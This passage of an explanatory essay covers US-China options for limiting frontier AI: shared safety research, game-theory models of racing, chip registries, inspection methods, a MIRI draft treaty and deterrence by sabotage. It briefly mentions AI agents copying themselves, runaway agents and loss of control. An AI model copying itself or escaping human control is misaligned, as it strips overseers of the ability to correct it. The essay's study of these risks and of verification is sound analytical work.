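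A shared review makes it harder for a negotiator to deny that a danger exists. But the review doesn't recommend policies, and it is hard to keep current. The 2026 edition predates Anthropic's announcement of Claude Mythos Preview in April and the attack on Hugging Face in July.

### The United Nations

The UN General Assembly created its own scientific panel on AI in August 2025 and appointed the 40 members in February 2026 by 117 votes to 2, with the United States voting against. The panel publishes an annual summary of the evidence, but it is not allowed to prescribe policy or study military uses of AI. Poorer countries may trust its summaries more than earlier reports, in which they had little say. The American vote makes the panel less useful as common ground between the United States and China, which prefers to deal with AI through the UN.

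In 2025, more than 200 researchers and former heads of state signed a call for binding international red lines on AI. The UN Security Council could in theory impose some, since its decisions can bind every UN member. But the United States and China can each veto them, so a binding rule would need both governments' consent.

The council first discussed AI in July 2023, when China's ambassador, Zhang Jun, said that people must be able to "press the stop button at critical moments". On September 23, 2026, Amodei and Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, briefed it on the risks, and Amodei argued for starting with narrow promises. The briefing brought the two companies' warnings to the governments with the most power to act on them, but it didn't commit the governments or the companies to anything.

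### What rivals can safely share

Cooperation on AI safety could protect people, but it could also help a rival. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues, 2025) covers four risks. Joint research might make all AI more capable, help the rival more than one's own country, reveal secrets, or give the rival a chance at sabotage.

American and Chinese experts could work fairly safely on a common definition of an AI incident. They could agree on which events count and what a report should contain without seeing each other's models. The work would mostly put existing knowledge into a standard form, so neither side would learn how to build a better system. The main danger is political, since governments often push for standards that favor their own companies.

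Tests of a model's hacking ability are much riskier. Testers use special instructions and tools to bring out a model's best performance, and a rival could use the same methods to make its own model a better hacker. The test would also give the rival's engineers a score to improve. To test whether a model could damage a power grid, testers might have to reveal how the grid works. Bucknall and colleagues therefore suggest that rivals keep to less sensitive subjects, such as how often a model produces false or biased content.

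Some safety research also has commercial value. Training a model on people's ratings of its answers makes it less likely to give harmful answers and more useful to customers. An American company that shared an improved version of this method might help a Chinese competitor win business.

Countries have shared safety technology before. In the early 1960s, the United States gave the Soviet Union basic designs for locks that prevent anyone from detonating a nuclear weapon without authorization. The locks were simple enough to explain without revealing how the weapons worked, and Americans were safer if Soviet weapons had them. Sharing a method for stopping AI agents from copying themselves might also make the country that shared it safer, if the method revealed little about the model.

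American and Chinese researchers are also used to working together. Since 2017, American AI safety researchers have had more co-authors in China than in any other foreign country, although most of their papers have no foreign co-authors. Bucknall and colleagues don't try to measure the benefits of cooperation, so a topic they consider safe for cooperation isn't necessarily worth much effort.

One topic they consider suitable is research on how to check what another country is doing with its AI chips. But a government that helped design the method could hide a flaw in it and later use that flaw to fake compliance. They suggest doing the work in public and paying outsiders to look for flaws.

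## How a US-China limit on AI development could be verified

On July 28, 2026, employees of the leading AI companies published an open letter titled "Pacing the Frontier". They warned that their companies may be close to automating AI research, that progress could then become too fast for anyone to control the results, and that competition discourages every company and country from slowing down alone. They asked the US government to support international work on technology and governance that would let the world "deliberately pace the frontier" of automated AI research.

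An open letter asking Washington for a way to slow AI drew 1,134 signatures on its first day, according to The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*. The signers included Dario Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta, Jakub Pachocki and Shengjia Zhao (Fortune, 2026). Zvi Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier* reprinted the letter with an early count of signers by company: 546 from Anthropic (about 10% of its staff), 350 from OpenAI (3%) and 199 from Google (2%). OpenAI and Anthropic also endorsed the letter as companies.

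The letter asks only for preparation, so people could sign it without believing it was time to slow down. Dean Ball of OpenAI doesn't know whether a slowdown will be necessary, but he signed because he thought it would be negligent to have no plan for one. Nate Soares of MIRI complained that the signers had played down the danger. He argued that officials would immediately close a bridge if experts disagreed this much about whether it would collapse.

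If Trump and Xi agreed to hold back their countries' most capable models, each government would need to know exactly what the other had promised and whether it was keeping the promise. Each would also need to detect a violation before the other gained much from it, and neither would want to reveal its companies' secrets in the process. Global coordination, the third step in Amodei's September plan, depends on solving these problems.

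Automated research makes the limit hard to define. Most proposals define it by the number of operations in a training run. An AI system that does research has already been trained, and it runs on the same kind of chips used to answer customers' questions. A limit on training alone would not prevent such systems from being used to look for better algorithms.

### Why each side races

Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) applied the prisoner's dilemma to AI companies, but the dilemma also fits their governments. The numbers in this table are illustrative, not estimates. Higher numbers are better outcomes, and the American result comes first.

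| | China paces | China races |
|---|---|---|
| **US paces** | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| **US races** | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

If China limits its AI development, the United States gets a payoff of 4 by racing and 3 by limiting its own. If China races, the United States gets 1 by racing and 0 by limiting. Racing is therefore the better choice for the United States whatever China does, and the same is true for China. So both race and get 1 each, although they would get 3 each if both limited development.

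The result changes if racing alone is also dangerous for the country that does it. Suppose that country might lose control of its AI in a disaster that hits both sides, which lowers its expected result from 4 to 2. If one side paces, the other now does better by pacing too, because 3 is more than 2. But if one side races, the other still does better by racing, so mutual pacing is stable only if each trusts the other to pace. If the United States thinks China will pace with probability *p*, it expects 3*p* from pacing and 2*p* + (1 − *p*), or 1 + *p*, from racing. Pacing is better when *p* is above one half. Shared research on risks could help by convincing both governments that the expected result of racing alone is 2 rather than 4.

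Inspections can deter a government from cheating even if it would get 4 by cheating undetected. Suppose each side detects cheating with probability *d*, and both race if either detects a violation. A government that cheats gets 4 if undetected and 1 if caught, for an average of 4(1 − *d*) + *d* = 4 − 3*d*. Keeping the agreement yields 3, so cheating has no advantage on average once *d* reaches 1/3.

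That requirement is encouragingly low, but it rises with the payoff from racing alone. If racing alone brought a lasting advantage worth 10 instead of 4, *d* would have to reach 7/9, or about 78%. False alarms also raise the requirement. With the payoff from racing alone still at 4, if inspectors wrongly reported cheating 10% of the time and the agreement then collapsed, complying would be worth only 2.8, and *d* would have to reach 40%.

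The model also leaves out how long cheating goes unnoticed. A country that cheats for a year before anyone notices keeps what it gained. The model treats the two countries as equals, though the United States is ahead and may think it has more to lose by slowing down. It also treats each country as a single decision-maker, though a company might cheat without its government's knowledge.

### What inspectors would have to check

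One of the most detailed studies of verification is by Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a working paper from the American research organization RAND. They consider agreements on large-scale AI, meaning the use of thousands of chips for several months. Developers and data centers would first declare what they were doing with their chips. Inspectors would then have to answer four questions:

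- Did the declared training and use happen as described?
- Do the declared models comply with the agreement, for example by passing a required safety test?
- Did the known data centers do anything they didn't declare?
- Does the country have hidden data centers?

A government that wants to cheat will do it where it is least likely to get caught, so *d* is about equal to the lowest chance of detection among the four questions.

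Baker and colleagues recommend six overlapping layers of verification. The three technical layers are security features inside the chips, taps on the network between chips, and sensors that measure things such as power use. The other three are whistleblower programs, staff interviews, and the work of intelligence agencies.

Unreliable methods can be useful in combination. Two independent methods that each detect a violation 20% of the time would together detect it 36% of the time, which is enough in the simple model. Six would detect it about 74% of the time. Real methods are less independent, because a well-hidden data center with a small, loyal staff might evade several of them at once.

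### MIRI's draft agreement

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at MIRI, 2025) proposes a much stricter limit than the open letter requires. The agreement is meant to halt progress toward superhuman AI until people can build it safely, which might take decades. The United States and China would lead a coalition to enforce the halt and be the first members of its governing council.

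The agreement would ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations, and the coalition would have to approve and monitor runs between 10²² and 10²⁴. The higher threshold is a hundredth of the one in Illinois, and a run that size would cost about $1.4 million at $2 per chip-hour. The ban would have covered DeepSeek's R1, which took about 4 × 10²⁴ operations to train. People could keep using existing models.

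Under the proposed agreement, nobody could keep more than 16 H100s, or equivalent chips, together outside a monitored site. The coalition would also ban research aimed at more capable general-purpose AI, and inspectors would interview researchers to check compliance. Countries that refused to join would face export controls and sanctions. As a last resort, members could act to disrupt a dangerous project. MIRI argues that the agreement could work without every country joining if its members controlled advanced chips, the factories that make them and access to cloud computing.

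Scher and colleagues acknowledge that under such an agreement the United States would give up its lead, everyone would lose some benefits of better AI, and governments would gain powers they could abuse. They also acknowledge that the political will for it doesn't exist. Their main argument is that even a 10% chance of human extinction is unacceptable. Someone who thinks the chance is far lower, or that a few years of caution would be enough, could reasonably find the drawbacks too great.

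The research ban is the hardest part to defend, because it would restrict what scientists can study and publish even if they never trained a large model. MIRI proposes reaching the full agreement in stages, beginning with measures that build confidence and make each country's activities more visible, so people who reject the ban could still support the early steps.

### Finding the chips

MIRI's *Summary* (2026) of an earlier verification paper describes three goals, the first of which is to track the location of AI chips. A registry would record who owns each advanced chip and where it is, from the time it leaves the factory until it is destroyed. Only a few companies can make such chips, so officials could count new ones as they left the factory.

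Inspectors could then check a random sample. If a country had registered 100,000 chips and secretly moved 1,000 of them, checking 300 at random would reveal at least one missing chip about 95% of the time. If the missing chips were H100s, they could perform about 3.5 × 10²⁴ operations in 100 days, more than three times the limit under MIRI's rules.

A government could evade the registry by buying through front companies, reporting working chips as destroyed or hiding chips it bought before the registry began. The United States already has trouble tracing chips. In 2024 the Commerce Department began investigating Megaspeed, a Singapore-based company suspected of diverting Nvidia chips to China. American agencies were still investigating in November 2026, according to The Korea Times' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI* (2026).

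A registry of AI chips would show who had computing power and where, which could help an enemy choose targets, but it would reveal nothing about the models. Parts of one already exist. The November export rule requires overseas data centers that serve Chinese companies to identify their users, and senators are considering proposals to track chips. In December 2025 Reuters reported that Nvidia had built optional software to estimate which country a chip is in, partly from how long the chip's messages take to reach Nvidia's servers. But American rules can't produce a list of the chips that Huawei makes and sells inside China, so Beijing would have to open its own records.

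Power use and satellite images can help reveal large, unregistered data centers. Performing 10²⁶ operations in 100 days would take about 29,000 H100s, which would draw about 40 megawatts with cooling, roughly as much as 30,000 American homes. A satellite could photograph the cooling equipment and electrical substation. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* calls techniques that need little or no access from the other country "national technical means". These techniques are available now and expose few company secrets.

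Satellite images are much less useful for finding small data centers than large ones. A run of 10²⁴ operations in 100 days would need only about 290 H100s, which would fit in a large room and draw about 0.4 megawatts. A government could also hide a larger data center underground or inside a factory that already uses a lot of electricity. Even when analysts find a data center, they can't tell from a photograph what its chips are computing.

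### Watching the chips at work

Inspectors inside a data center could count the chips, seal the machines and compare the building with its plans to look for hidden rooms. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) uses similar methods at nuclear sites. Governments could adopt them fairly quickly once they agreed to let inspectors in. The host country could still delay a visit while it moved chips elsewhere. It would also worry about espionage, since the arrangement of the machines can reveal how a company trains its models.

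Inspectors could attach power meters to the machines to find out what the chips have been doing. Suppose a company has 10,000 H100s, which can perform about 3.5 × 10²⁵ operations in 100 days. The meters show that the chips were heavily used the whole time, but the company declares only one training run of 10²⁵ operations and says its software was inefficient. Inspectors would have to work out how fast the run should have gone before they could accuse the company of hiding the rest of the computation.

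A network tap gives more detail by recording a sample of the data that passes between chips. It is also harder to build because engineers would have to redesign equipment close to the chips to capture all the traffic. Encryption could make the recordings useless unless the company shared the key. Either kind of device might contain hidden tools for spying or sabotage, so Baker and colleagues recommend simple designs that both sides can examine. They also warn that precise monitoring might require millions of devices.

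Chips could also record their own activity. "Secure boot" makes a chip run only approved basic software, which could produce a signed record of every job. In a stricter version, the chip would slow down or stop unless it regularly received permission to continue. These features could give inspectors the clearest view of a chip's work, but current ones are probably too easy to hack. In 2020 a graduate student with a laptop broke one of Intel's certified security modules. Engineers often can't repair a flaw built into a chip, and replacing four million H100s at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion.

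Governments also have to trust that the features do only what the designers claim. In July 2025 China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia over concerns that someone could track its H20 chips or shut them down remotely. Nvidia denied that the chips had backdoors. China would be even more suspicious of an American chip with an official tracking device or off switch, and the United States would be just as suspicious of a Chinese one.

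Inspectors could check whether a company carried out a declared training run as it claimed. The company would save copies of the model at intervals during training, along with its code and data. Inspectors would choose a few intervals at random, repeat that part of the training and compare the results with the saved copies. They could also test the finished model for dangerous abilities. These checks might reveal that the company had used forbidden data or lied about its methods, but they couldn't reveal a separate run that it never declared. A company might also invent a training history that passed the checks, and researchers don't yet have a complete defense against that.

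This check would expose the most valuable secrets, including the model itself. Baker and colleagues suggest doing it in a small computing center that both countries guard. The inspecting country would supply and protect the computers so that it could trust the results. The country under inspection would control what left the building, perhaps allowing only a "pass" or "fail". The UK AI Security Institute has run a pilot of confidential model testing with Anthropic and the nonprofit OpenMined. That experience is useful, but Britain and Anthropic weren't trying to deceive each other, as the United States and China might be.

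### People who know the secret

Large AI projects are hard to keep secret because so many people work on them. OpenAI credited 287 people with contributing to GPT-4, and Google credited 1,254 for Gemini. An agreement could let employees meet inspectors in private and report violations anonymously for a reward. They could reveal almost any violation, from a hidden data center to a tampered sensor. The two governments could limit leaks by agreeing in advance on what employees may discuss. These measures need no new technology, so they could begin well before the chip devices are ready.

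The Soviet biological weapons program is a warning against relying on insiders to reveal violations. The Soviet Union signed the 1972 treaty banning such weapons and then secretly employed tens of thousands of people to develop them. Western governments suspected the program but had little firm evidence of its scale until Vladimir Pasechnik, a senior scientist, defected in 1989. An engineer on a secret Chinese AI project would take a great risk by talking to American inspectors, and an American who revealed a classified project could go to prison.

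Automation will weaken verification that relies on whistleblowers. A company whose AI systems do most of its research needs fewer engineers, so fewer people could report a secret project. Electricians and builders would still know about a new data center, but they might not know what its chips were doing.

### How close the methods are to use

In July 2025 Baker and colleagues judged that whistleblowers, interviews and intelligence work could provide some assurance of compliance with fairly little preparation. They thought governments could probably get around the technical methods until engineers improved them substantially. They also found that very few people were working on most of the problems. One leading approach, which attaches secure devices to chips, received $4.1 million in grants in 2024, far less than frontier companies spend on a single model.

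*Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, 2025), an Oxford study from the same month, is somewhat more optimistic. It concludes that countries could verify rules for AI in data centers within a few years if they made a serious effort. But Harack expects severe political difficulties with detailed rules for mobile AI devices, such as weapons. A limit on training might therefore be easier to verify than the promise on military AI that Trump and Xi reportedly made in Shenzhen.

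More recently, Chinese and Western researchers have studied the problem together. *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026), published through the Safe AI Forum, which also organizes the IDAIS meetings, describes approaches based on oversight, technical proofs and infrastructure. According to the paper, these methods vary in maturity and need more testing. Joint research is especially valuable because China is unlikely to trust a device that only Americans have examined.

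### What carries over from nuclear arms control

American and Soviet negotiators solved some of the same problems. In 1972 they agreed not to interfere with each other's spy satellites or deliberately hide missiles from them. Under a 1987 treaty on medium-range missiles, each country stationed inspectors outside a missile factory in the other for 13 years. The two countries also told each other where their nuclear weapons bases were, even though this could have helped an attacker. An AI agreement could borrow these methods, along with the cameras, seals and escorts that the IAEA uses.

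Nuclear negotiators also learned to leave out what they couldn't check. In 1963 they couldn't agree on how many inspections a ban on underground tests would require. They instead banned tests in the air, in space and under water, because each country could detect those from outside. The United States and China could likewise start by limiting very large training runs, which need data centers that are hard to hide, and leave smaller runs for later.

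AI models are harder to inspect safely than missiles because anyone who copies a model's weights has the model. The quantities inspectors would measure are also much less stable. For decades, the IAEA has treated 8 kilograms of plutonium as roughly the amount a country needs for a bomb, but Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that better algorithms cut the computing needed for a given AI ability to a third every year.

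This soon weakens any fixed threshold. The next table starts with a model that takes 10²⁴ operations to train today, and shows how long training a model of the same ability would take on 16 H100s, the most MIRI would allow outside a monitored site.

| Years of algorithmic progress | Operations needed | Training time on 16 H100s |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10²⁴ | 5 years |
| 1 | 3.3 × 10²³ | 20 months |
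| 3 | 3.7 × 10²² | 10 weeks |
| 5 | 4.1 × 10²¹ | 1 week |

After five years, a developer could train this model with fewer than the 10²² operations at which MIRI's monitoring begins. A sudden discovery could make this possible sooner. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, provided about two years' worth of progress on its own.

MIRI would ban the relevant research to prevent this. Without such a ban, governments would have to either keep lowering the thresholds until they were monitoring ordinary computers or accept that an agreement can only delay dangerous abilities. Baker and colleagues favor having inspectors concentrate on the most capable models while governments use the delay to build defenses, before the same abilities become cheap to develop.

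Developers can also spread training over many small sites. In 2024 the start-up Prime Intellect trained a modest language model on up to 112 H100s, in groups of eight across three continents. At about 6 × 10²² operations, the run would have needed approval under MIRI's rules, but each group of chips was small enough to escape monitoring. Nuclear inspectors have missed hidden work even at sites they knew well. In the 1980s, Iraq carried out part of its secret weapons program in undeclared buildings at a complex that the IAEA regularly visited.

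Even good inspection methods depend on political support. American and Russian inspections under the New START nuclear treaty stopped during the pandemic in 2020 and didn't resume, and Russia suspended its participation in 2023. A crisis over Taiwan could similarly disrupt an AI agreement.

### Deterrence by threat of sabotage

If inspections prove too weak or too intrusive, the two countries might rely on threats instead. *Superintelligence Strategy*, a March 2025 paper by Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI, describes this alternative. They argue that if one country tries to gain a decisive advantage through AI, its rivals can sabotage the project. They call this "Mutual Assured AI Malfunction", by analogy with mutual assured destruction in nuclear deterrence.

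A rival might secretly corrupt a training run. If that failed, it might launch cyberattacks on the data center or its power supply, and finally bomb the data center. Hendrycks and his co-authors think that fear of such attacks already restrains countries to some extent. They want governments to make the threat more predictable by explaining what would provoke an attack, and to build data centers away from cities so that an attack would kill fewer people.

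This approach is attractive because neither country has to sign a treaty or admit inspectors. But each still has to detect the other's project and sabotage it successfully. If sabotage after detection succeeds with probability *s* in the earlier model, the country that raced gets 1 when it succeeds and 4 when it fails. With a probability of detection *d*, the expected payoff from racing alone is 4 − 3*ds*, so *d* times *s* must be at least 1/3 to deter it. A 60% chance of detection and a 50% chance of success give only 30%, which isn't enough.

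The political scientist Jason Ross Arnold argues that countries will find it harder to observe each other's progress than the strategy's proponents acknowledge. A breakthrough in algorithms might leave few visible signs until a country used it. Deterrence therefore requires much of the same information as a verified agreement, but countries would have to gather it without inspectors.

Strategists at RAND have also questioned the comparison with nuclear deterrence. A nuclear power threatens to retaliate after an attack, whereas a country using this strategy threatens to attack first, over research that the other side may consider peaceful. The other side might respond by dispersing its data centers or moving them underground, which would make a later agreement harder to verify.

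Sabotage may also cause only a short delay. The computer worm Stuxnet, widely attributed to the United States and Israel, destroyed about a thousand Iranian centrifuges around 2010, but Iran replaced them and later expanded its program. A developer that keeps copies of its model elsewhere could resume training as soon as it found more chips.

MIRI's draft also allows countries to disrupt a dangerous project as a last resort, but only after they have agreed on what is forbidden and tried other forms of pressure. Without that agreement, a country could easily mistake a runaway AI agent for the start of sabotage. The incident channel that Bessent and He discussed in September might prevent this mistake, but it was not yet operational in mid-November, according to VOA's *US, nine partners sign SI supply chain accord ahead of Trump-Xi meeting* (2026).
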